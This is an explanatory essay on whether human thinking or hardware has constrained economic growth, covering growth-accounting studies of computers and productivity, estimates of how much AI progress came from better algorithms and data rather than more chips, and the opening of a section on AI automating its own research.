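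In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers may be of little use without some other input that grew much more slowly, possibly human thinking. They may also have been too small a part of the economy to matter much. Firms may have needed years to reorganise around them, and statisticians may have missed some of the gains. The economic case for general-purpose AI systems depends largely on how much of the missing productivity growth is explained by the slow growth of human thinking.

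### Splitting work and machines into hardware and software

Growiec and colleagues tried to measure hardware and software, both in the broad sense, in the United States from 1968 to 2019. Official statistics don't use these categories, so the researchers had to divide labour and capital between them.

For labour they used O*NET, a US database that rates what people do in almost 1,000 occupations. They averaged each occupation's ratings for physical work, such as operating vehicles, repeating the same motions and manual dexterity, on a scale from 0 to 100. They treated this score as the percentage of the job that was physical and the rest as human cognitive work, so a job scoring 30 counted as 30% physical and 70% cognitive. Combining these shares with the hours worked in each occupation, they found that cognitive work made up about 64% of US labour in 2019, six percentage points more than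 in 1968.

The increase is small partly because the ratings all come from one recent version of the database. A secretary in 1968 counts as doing the same mix of work as a secretary in 2019, so the total changes only when people move between occupations.

For capital, the researchers counted buildings entirely as hardware and intellectual property entirely as digital software. Equipment was harder to classify because a modern machine tool contains both moving parts and code. They split each of 25 categories of equipment between hardware and software based on its users' jobs, counting more of it as hardware the more manual those jobs were. They say they lack the data to check this assumption.

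Although the framework defines computers as hardware, the assumption counts much of the spending on them as digital software, because people with cognitive jobs use most of the computers. By this method, digital software made up about 43% of US capital in 1968, when few offices had a computer, and about 48% in 2019. These figures therefore combine code, other intellectual property and office equipment.

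### Where the growth came from

Growth accounting divides an economy's growth among its inputs. Each input's contribution is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. If an input receives 40% of income and grows by 2.8% a year, it contributes about 1.1 percentage points.

US output grew by 2.71% a year over the period. Dividing each contribution by the growth rate gives the average income shares below.

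| Input | Growth per year | Share of income | Contribution (points) | Part of all growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 2.8% | 40% | 1.13 | 41.7% |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 16% | 0.75 | 27.9% |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 23% | 0.64 | 23.7% |
| Physical labour | 0.8% | 21% | 0.17 | 6.1% |

The remaining 0.02 points are unexplained. Human cognitive work grew no faster than physical capital, but it contributed the most because it received a much larger share of income.

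Software in the broad sense grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%. This seems to contradict the idea that software was the bottleneck, since an input that grows faster than the others normally becomes less scarce.

The large contribution of human cognitive work doesn't settle which was the constraint either, because a bottleneck may contribute very little to growth if its supply barely increases. If a restaurant with one cook expands from ten tables to twelve and serves a few more meals, growth accounting attributes the extra meals to the tables, because the number of cooks hasn't changed. But if the cook is already struggling to keep up, a second cook would help far more than a thirteenth table.

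### Which input became scarcer?

An input's earnings are a better guide to its scarcity. Growiec and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between hardware and software, which makes them fairly weak complements. They assume an elasticity of only 0.36 between human cognitive work and digital software, and treat muscles and machines as perfect substitutes.

Human cognitive work's share of the income that goes to software is

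$$\pi_H = \beta\left(\frac{H/H_0}{S/S_0}\right)^{\omega}, \qquad \beta = 0.71,\quad \omega = -1.74$$

where $H$ is human cognitive work, $S$ is all software in the broad sense, and $H_0$ and $S_0$ are their averages over the period. Since $H$ grew by 2.8% a year and $S$ by 3.5%, the fraction in brackets shrank. The exponent is negative, so the share rose. If every input grew at a steady rate, people's share of software income went from about 50% in 1968 to about 86% in 2019.

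A similar formula gives software's share of all income. Its exponent is only −0.2, and the share slipped from about 58% to 55%.

The apparent contradiction arises because software here includes both programs and human thinking. Programs multiplied so quickly that software as a whole became slightly less scarce relative to hardware, while human thinking became much scarcer relative to programs. In the lecture slides *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, Growiec (2025) therefore identifies human cognitive work as the scarce input in a digital economy with partial automation.

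The same parameters also imply how much output would have risen, starting from the period's average, if just one input had increased.

| Input increased alone | Output if it doubles | Output if it grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | +24% | +47% |
| Physical capital | +21% | 18 times |
| Physical labour | +17% | 18 times |
| Digital software | +8% | +12% |

Unlimited digital software would have raised output by only 12%, because people still had to do their part of the thinking. If programs could have replaced that work too, output could have risen to at most about 61 times its original level, even with no extra hardware. This comparison is the strongest numerical support for the claim that a system able to replace all human thinking is worth far more than any number of partial tools.

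The table gives less support to the idea that human thinking was *the* constraint on the economy. Doubling physical capital would have helped almost as much as doubling human cognitive work, and further increases in capital would have helped far more than further increases in cognitive work. In this model, a shortage of human thinking severely limited what programs could achieve, but more machines and buildings would still have made the country much richer.

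### How much depends on the assumptions?

Every new idea counts as software in this framework, so Growiec and colleagues represent technical progress by adding 1.5% a year to both human cognitive work and digital software, and nothing to hardware. Without this addition, software in the broad sense grew by 2.0% a year, only slightly faster than hardware at 1.8%.

The addition, roughly 0.84 of the 2.71 points of growth, also determines which input ranks first in the growth accounts. If technical progress were counted separately, physical capital would be the largest of the four inputs at 0.64 points, followed by human cognitive work and digital software at about 0.52 each.

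Faster chips also count as more hardware, even though engineers' ideas made them faster. Crediting those ideas to software would attribute more growth to software and less to hardware, while moving office computers back into hardware would do the opposite. These are accounting choices, and data on growth cannot show which is right.

Reporting the elasticities to two decimal places also makes them look more certain than they are, because Growiec and colleagues didn't estimate them. They chose seven parameters, including the 1.5%, so that the model would roughly match average growth, labour's average share of income, and the roughly 10% higher hourly pay for cognitive work than for manual work. They also ruled out values that made pay or the labour share swing implausibly. Many other combinations could probably meet these criteria. The tiny unexplained remainder in the accounts isn't independent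 confirmation, since matching average growth was one of the aims.

The elasticity of 0.36 matters most because, at the same growth rates, an elasticity above 1 would imply that human cognitive work's share of software income had *fallen*.

The calibration also fits poorly with labour's share of all income, which economists can observe. Again assuming steady growth, it implies that this share rose from about 53% to 62% between 1968 and 2019, but Growiec and colleagues themselves list a falling labour share among the trends of the digital era. Rising profits from market power could explain some of the mismatch, because the model doesn't allow for changes in firms' profit margins. Still, if human thinking was becoming so scarce, we would expect workers as a group to have received a larger share.

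Growiec and colleagues tested one of their weaker assumptions, that the mix of tasks within each job never changes. They took trends from a study of how jobs changed in West Germany from the 1970s onwards and applied them to the United States. To cover the whole period, they drew straight lines between four surveys and extended them.

| | Fixed job tasks | Changing job tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work's part of growth | 41.7% | 42.4% |
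| Digital software's part | 27.9% | 47.4% |
| Physical capital's part | 23.7% | 12.4% |
| Physical labour's part | 6.1% | −4.1% |
| Growth of software in the broad sense | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Growth of hardware in the broad sense | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Assumed technical progress | 1.5% | 0.7% |

Digital software then becomes the largest contributor. Even without the assumed progress, software grows by 3.2% a year, compared with 0.7% for hardware. The elasticity between human cognitive work and digital software changes only slightly, to 0.39. But Growiec and colleagues regard this version as an upper bound on how much jobs changed. German jobs also may not have changed in the same way as American ones.

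The claim that software outgrew hardware is therefore better supported than the ranking of the four inputs. Whether human thinking is scarce depends on the elasticity, which has to be estimated from other evidence.

### What cheaper computers did for growth

Other economists had studied computers and growth for decades using the more familiar division between workers and capital. They count computers and software as two kinds of capital and usually leave new ideas in a remainder called *multifactor productivity*.

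The simplest answer to Solow's puzzle is that there weren't enough computers, which would explain it without any bottleneck. Oliner and Sichel (1994) concluded that nobody should have expected computer hardware to add much to growth in the 1980s. If computers earn 1% of all income, for example, 25% annual growth in the stock of computers adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the economy's growth.

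By the late 1990s there were many more computers, and growth did pick up. Oliner and Sichel (2000) found in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that the contribution to growth from using information technology surged in the second half of the decade. A presentation by Sichel separates the contributions of software and hardware to annual growth in output per hour, in percentage points.

| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
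|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Communication equipment | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Software | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

"Software" here means computer programs as a form of capital, without the human thinking that Growiec includes. Computers contributed more to growth than programs until 2004 and less afterwards. Economist Dale Jorgenson's *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* similarly identifies computers as the main force behind the faster growth after 1995, with software and communication equipment also important. The paper finds that capital of all kinds was the largest source of US growth throughout the postwar period, which fits Growiec's figures when technical progress is counted separately.

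The boom suggests that hardware was a constraint at the time. According to a note to Raduchel's *The Economics of Software* (2006), semiconductor and computer prices fell by 15% a year before 1995 and by 28% a year afterward. Firms bought a lot more computers, and output per hour grew faster. Cheaper chips would have made little difference if human thinking had been the only thing in short supply.

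The slump in growth after 2004 suggests that something other than hardware had become scarce. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) argues that chips kept improving rapidly and that official price indexes missed much of the improvement. Yet the contribution of computers, communication equipment and software to growth fell by more than half. Firms evidently found it harder to turn better chips into more output. But the financial crisis also held back investment, and growth accounts can't show that the scarce input was human thinking.

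After 2004, information technology, including efficiency gains in producing it, still contributed 0.64 percentage points to annual productivity growth, more than a third of the total. Byrne and colleagues find this notable because the income from IT capital was still small and the industries that make it never reached 7% of business output.

This small share is informative because an input that gets much cheaper takes up a growing share of spending only if it can easily replace other inputs. A rise or fall in the share over time should therefore help show whether digital technology depends on scarce complements.

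### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested whether information could easily replace everything else in production. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by 53% a year since 1940. If information could replace other inputs easily, growth should eventually explode. If it couldn't, better computers would eventually stop mattering because, as Nordhaus put it, "the economy does not run on bits alone".

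Nordhaus looked for signs of the explosive case in US data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | What he found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes: by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
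| Information capital is a rising part of all capital | Yes, though computers' part had recently fallen |
| Hidden gains are appearing outside the technology industries | No |

Even the two positive results implied that, if past trends continued, an explosion was at least a century or so away. He defined an explosion as growth of more than 20% a year.

These results suggest that digital technology alone wasn't enough to speed up growth. They don't show what was missing, because Nordhaus's model has only two inputs, information capital and everything else. The missing input could have been thinking, energy or skilled electricians.

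The absence of a growth boom is weaker evidence for a bottleneck than it looks. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, capital improves by 10% a year and replaces labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1.25, yet growth takes about 70 years to rise beyond the range of the chart. An economy with no bottleneck could therefore look ordinary for decades, so the missing boom is little evidence against elasticities slightly above 1. His review of other estimates suggests that the elasticity between information capital and other inputs is above 1, although for equipment it may have dropped below 1 since 2000.

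Consumer spending may also explain part of the gap. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of spending since 1929 and found that people tend to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on things whose prices fall fastest, so products with rapid technical progress count for less in total growth. The effect was small, about 0.1 points a year, but it was unrelated to any shortage of thinking in production.

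Some of the signs have become stronger since then. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab dropped the test of capital relative to output because the ratio might well fall during a growth explosion, if each machine produced much more.

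The rising share of software and research is hard to reconcile with the idea that digital software strongly complements everything else. But firms pay people to write programs and do research, so part of what the statistics record as capital is the product of human cognitive work.

### Does software replace workers?

The most direct challenge to the figure of 0.36 comes from South Korea, where accounting rules require firms to list the software they buy as a separate asset. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2024) used these records to estimate how easily software and equipment each replace labour.

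"Is Software Eating the World?" compares firms in regions with different wages, assuming that software and equipment cost about the same everywhere. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between equipment and labour and 1.6 between software and labour. Where wages are 10% higher, a firm would therefore use about 6% more equipment per worker and 16% more software. Higher wages raise spending on labour relative to equipment but lower it relative to software, because equipment per worker rises by less than wages and software per worker by more.

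By their calculation, the rise of software explains two-thirds of the fall in labour's share of Korean income between 1990 and 2018. About half of the effect came from software replacing workers and half from higher markups, the gap between firms' prices and their costs. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Aum and Shin (2022) also found that firms with more software relative to their output went on to have faster growth in sales and productivity. (Well-run firms may also buy more software, so the software need not be the cause.)

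This contradicts Growiec's calibration on an important point. If software substitutes for labour with an elasticity of 1.6, adding more software raises output without limit, and a collection of partial tools could be very valuable. Aum and Shin's account also explains the falling labour share, which the calibration gets wrong. They estimated their elasticities from differences between firms, whereas Growiec and colleagues chose theirs to fit a few national averages.

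But the two figures measure different things. Aum and Shin include manual work in labour, and they count only programs bought from outside the firm as software. A payroll program can replace clerks while making the accountant who checks its output more valuable. An average over all staff then makes software look like a substitute for labour, even though it depends on some people's thinking.

Timing could also reconcile them. In the earlier example of a job with two sub-tasks, machines replace people until machines do all the work they can. People and machines become complements only after that. Korean firms may still have had plenty of easily automated work. If so, an elasticity measured there would be weak evidence of what happens when that work runs out.

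The Korean estimates are good evidence that digital software can replace a lot of human work without general-purpose AI, but much weaker evidence that firms could have kept replacing work indefinitely with the same kind of software.

### The hidden cost of reorganising

A new computer system is rarely useful on the day it arrives. The organization first has to redesign work around it, train staff and fix faults. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that official statistics miss most of the investment in this work, and that this distorts measured productivity.

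Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a day. For two years, ten of them stop producing to reorganise the firm around new software. Output drops to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers are building something valuable. When they return to their jobs, everyone produces 1.2 units. Measured productivity then rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2, although the real improvement is only a fifth, from 1 to 1.2. The three economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity dips and then climbs over time.

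Raduchel, who had advised on more than a hundred corporate reorganisations, says that packaged software never made up more than 5% of a project's cost and that nobody tracked the other 95%. Most of the money went to configuration, testing and tuning, with perhaps a hundred testers for every designer. These are one practitioner's estimates, and others in the industry put testing closer to half of development costs. Raduchel also describes companies that tracked down retired programmers and offered them $75,000 to explain what they had done ten years earlier.

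These costs are the most concrete evidence for the claim about human thinking. Firms could buy chips and copy programs cheaply, but the people who could make those programs work in a particular business were scarce. A general-purpose AI system that could do the redesign and testing would remove much of this cost, whereas another narrow program would add more to install and test.

Raduchel also objects to treating software as an input. In his view, it embodies the production function, the way a firm turns its inputs into output. If so, the elasticity between software and labour may not be stable, because each new system changes how the firm combines its inputs.

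The J-curve could also mean that the bottleneck is temporary. Firms bought personal computers from the early 1980s, but productivity didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. In *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on the work of Byrne and colleagues, Syverson points out that productivity growth during electrification slowed at about the same stage as it did in 2004–2012, then accelerated. If slow growth reflects the time firms take to learn to use a technology, human thinking need not be a permanent limit. The weakness of this argument is that almost any slow period can be explained as an investment phase until the boom arrives.

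Brynjolfsson thinks the productivity boom has arrived. In an analysis reported by Fortune (2026), he found that US productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and that the country was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". He added that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, disagrees. Its *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that output growth rose to about 5% a year in the late 1990s. It compares the recent figures instead with those from 2009, when productivity rose because firms cut labour faster than output fell.

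## How much of AI's progress has come from better algorithms rather than more chips?

AI researchers have a similar dispute about what limits AI itself. From here on, "hardware" means only chips, and "software" means only the methods and data used with them, as these researchers use the terms.

### Cheap computers and missing ideas

In the 1980s and 1990s, several prominent researchers argued that faster computers alone would more or less bring human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, trace the argument to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. The argument was that processing power beyond that of a human brain would become cheap within a few decades and software with broadly human abilities would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060.

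Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg doubted the second step. Sandberg's blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), notes that since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Faster computers had helped with chess and computer vision, but better programs often brought larger improvements. Perhaps progress in AI depended on a few rare inventions, each of which required the one before. If so, 10,000 researchers probably couldn't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

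Chips would keep getting cheaper during the wait. Once someone found the missing idea, there would be a *hardware overhang*, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. Developers could then run a huge number of copies at once. If the software came early, the first human-level AI would need about as much computing as its developers could afford, and they could add copies only as fast as they got more chips. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would bring gradual change and a late one sudden change.

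The first step of the hardware argument has held up fairly well. An H100, a common AI chip, performs up to about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second and cost about $3.44 an hour to rent in 2024, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Restrepo puts the human brain at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second, so matching one takes between five chips, at about $17 an hour, and 500 chips, at about $1,700 an hour. Given how much professional work general models can already do, the 2060 date now looks late.

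Shulman and Sandberg were right that AI needed new ideas as well as chips. But once researchers had methods that could learn from almost any amount of data, the link between computing power and performance turned out to be much stronger than it looked in 2010. Progress was also closer to the gradual case, because there was no stock of idle chips for a late breakthrough to use. Developers kept buying more compute, and the amount behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

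Training does leave a smaller overhang, though. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text, and generating a token takes about two. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could in principle generate 45 trillion tokens. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is about 100,000 copies running continuously. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real number would be lower, but a company with enough chips to train a model still has enough to run many copies of it.

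### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much less compute it takes to reach it each year. If one model needed 1,000 units of compute to reach some score and a model released a year later needs 400, efficiency has risen 2.5-fold.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is a popular yardstick because anyone with a few chips can now try to match it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Over seven years, that is

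$$700^{1/7} \approx 2.5$$

or about 2.5-fold a year.

Training time isn't quite the same as compute, however. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the figure to an estimated 707-fold gain on fixed hardware. That estimate includes techniques that make the same chips work faster, such as less precise arithmetic. The gain is only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year when measured in operations rather than time, or roughly 27- to 41-fold over the seven years.

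Training costs have also fallen. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and says he can now beat its score for about $73. This 600-fold drop averages about 2.5-fold a year, but part of it comes from cheaper chips. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* breaks down the savings in an earlier replication by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024. Chips had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and the replication needed about a third as many operations as the original. Better use of the chips accounts for the remaining factor of 2 to 2.5, although the post warns that its inputs could easily be off by a factor of four.

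| GPT-2 measure, 2019–2026 | Approximate fall | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training time on the same chips | 700-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Training cost, including cheaper chips | 600-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Operations, with better data and better use of it | 300-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Operations, with the same data | 30-fold | 1.6-fold |

The last row comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Spread over those 22 months, the gain would be 6.5-fold a year. But METR found that most of the first 20 records used or adapted techniques that existed elsewhere. Techniques used unchanged account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones for 3.0-fold and new inventions for only 1.6-fold. Contestants spent much of their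 time catching up on several years of research, so it makes more sense to spread the gain over the seven years since GPT-2.

Progress at this scale is still cheap. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates from interviews with two prolific contributors that another 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, which costs very roughly $2,500. A test run takes less than two minutes, whereas developers of the largest models may have to spend millions of dollars to test an idea.

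### Dividing the credit

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Meanwhile, the compute that developers used for notable models roughly doubled every six months.

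Researchers usually multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get *effective compute*, so a developer with twice as much of each has four times the effective compute. Counting doublings is a simple way to divide the credit, because doublings add up. Halving the compute requirement every eight months contributes 1.5 doublings a year, and the growth in compute contributes two.

| Compute needed halves every | Doublings a year from algorithms | Doublings a year from compute | Algorithms' share |
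|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.4 | 2 | 55% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2 | 43% |
| 14 months | 0.9 | 2 | 30% |

On the central estimate, algorithms account for 43% of the progress and compute for 57%. This fits Ho and colleagues' conclusion that compute contributed more.

The estimate has a statistical problem, because developers choose how much compute to use and that choice may depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the data don't fully record the quality of those methods. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, the calculation attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and understates algorithmic progress. It overstates progress if the best methods instead come from teams with little compute, which need them most. Anson Ho, the lead author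 of the 2024 paper, takes the objection seriously and accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's.

Some software work gets counted as hardware growth. As chips get faster and companies link more of them together, it gets harder to keep them all busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that trains bigger models than it did a year ago while using the same fraction of its chips' capacity. To outsiders, its compute seems to have grown a lot and its algorithms seem not to have improved, even though its engineers may have worked all year to make the larger system usable. Hardware also contributes to gains credited to algorithms, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research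 compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

### Improvements that need scale

A more basic problem is that multiplying the two factors assumes an algorithm helps as much with ten chips as with 100,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training both old and new designs.

Researchers started with a small *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They varied one component at a time and measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together with the switch from an older design, the *LSTM*, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. The improvements therefore partly overlap, and combining the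 gains claimed in individual papers exaggerates progress.

Then they compared LSTMs and transformers at different sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 (after a standard adjustment) and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extended the trend to 2023 training budgets, just two changes accounted for most of the historical gain.

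| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the gain, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second change is the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which told developers to increase data as fast as model size. An earlier rule had favoured bigger models with less data. That hardly matters for a small model but wastes a lot of compute on a large one. (It isn't clear how many developers had actually followed the earlier rule.)

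The 3,360-fold total is less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues take from the 2024 estimate. Better data, or many small innovations they didn't test, could explain the gap. For very small models, their total is only about 76-fold, even when they include estimates from the literature for data and other improvements. With a budget of $10^{16}$ operations, which is tiny by modern standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold. Moore's law, the regular doubling of what fits on a chip, gives a 32-fold gain over ten years, so someone who trained models that small would have gained more from better chips.

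An invented example shows what this does to the split. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

| Algorithms | Compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

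Better algorithms would not have raised capability here without more compute, while more compute would have raised it even with the old algorithms. The first and last rows alone don't show this. Between them, capability rose 100-fold and compute rose tenfold, so the usual method would attribute the other factor of ten to algorithms and give algorithms and compute equal credit.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

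Cunningham and colleagues think this work shows conclusively that the usual formula is wrong. Epoch AI is more cautious, because the LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ operations and the 2023 compute budgets are more than 100,000 times larger. The trend could change between those scales. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and a similar effort might have improved large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two big changes still explain most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. The evidence that transformers gain more from scale is good, but the figure of 352 is very uncertain.

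Researchers may also have found algorithms that work well with a lot of compute because they had a lot of it. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for different algorithms, which matters for whether AI research could speed up with a fixed supply of chips.

### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training text. Beren (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, though he sees signs that changes to the algorithms themselves have begun to matter more. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter far larger collections with trained classifiers and add text that other models generated.

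Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a 2026 experiment that separated the effects of data and training recipe by training small models with one year's published recipe and another year's public data. At $10^{19}$ operations, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

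Again the gains don't multiply. The joint gain in the experiment was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the individual gains would give 44-fold.

The test used fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, which data filtered for educational web pages may suit especially well. Small models also have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. The comparison also leaves out the main benefit of many new recipes, which is making very large training runs possible.

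*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also objects that GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text about ten times, and that OpenAI didn't yet know how much data a model of that size needed. Training once on a larger collection would have made GPT-2 much more efficient, even if the text had been no better. The post attributes only a two- to fourfold gain to data quality. The share of progress credited to data therefore depends on whether knowing how to use data counts as an algorithmic improvement.

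Training on data from other models can also make efficiency look better than it is. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the compute. But BERT had to be trained first, and efficiency estimates usually leave out that compute.

### What happens after the main training run

Most of these estimates cover *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. *Reasoning models* learn in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

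Part of that gain comes from moving compute from training to use. Suppose an ordinary model takes 100 units of compute to train and one unit for every million answers. A reasoning model of the same ability takes ten units to train but ten for every million answers, because it writes much more per answer. After ten million answers, both have used the same total compute, and beyond that the reasoning model has used more. A measure based only on training compute still counts the reasoning model as ten times more efficient, however often people use it.

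Even so, post-training probably explains a lot of recent progress. GPT-5 beat the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, even though OpenAI likely used less compute to train GPT-5. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. More chips for training can't explain that improvement, although companies did need more chips to run the models.

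### The newest estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale to compare models over many years. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods and data. Its central estimate is a sixfold efficiency gain a year. The scores of the leading models rose by 0.55 points a year, and better software contributed about 0.3 points of that, a little over half.

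Estimates of software progress range from no gain to 50-fold a year, depending heavily on the choice of Llama family. On the points scale, software contributes 0.1 to 0.5 points, so its share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Software's share if compute grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | GPT-2-sized models, same data | 1.6-fold | 25% |
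| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models, recipe and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 25% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Large budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 35% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 43% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many tests, some post-training | 6-fold | 56% |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 62% |

The low figures come from small models and the high ones from large models and broader tests, as one would expect if many improvements need scale and post-training adds further gains. The estimates therefore conflict less than they appear to. They are also less independent than they appear, since Anson Ho led the work behind the last three rows. Ho's own rough estimate is an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

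Progress may also have sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, a few months before reasoning models appeared. But their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none, so this result is only suggestive by itself.

More compute was probably the larger source of progress until about 2023. Since then, better methods, data and post-training together have probably contributed at least half of the progress, though much of their benefit would have been impossible to get with 2012 chips. The estimates for recent years are the least reliable because there is little public data on how much compute developers have used since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish this data, which would narrow the range of estimates considerably.

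## Could AI research speed up if the supply of chips stood still?

If developers had only the chips they already own, further progress would have to come from better methods and data. People used to do nearly all the research to improve these, but AI now does a growing part of it. Better AI could therefore speed up research, which would produce still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

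This loop can be fast because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas making more chips requires factories that take years to build. The loop has already begun. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But AI still has clear weaknesses. For example, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

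Many technologies have a loop of this kind, and whether it causes an explosion depends on how strong the loop is. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, and that hasn't caused an explosion.

### When does the loop sustain itself?

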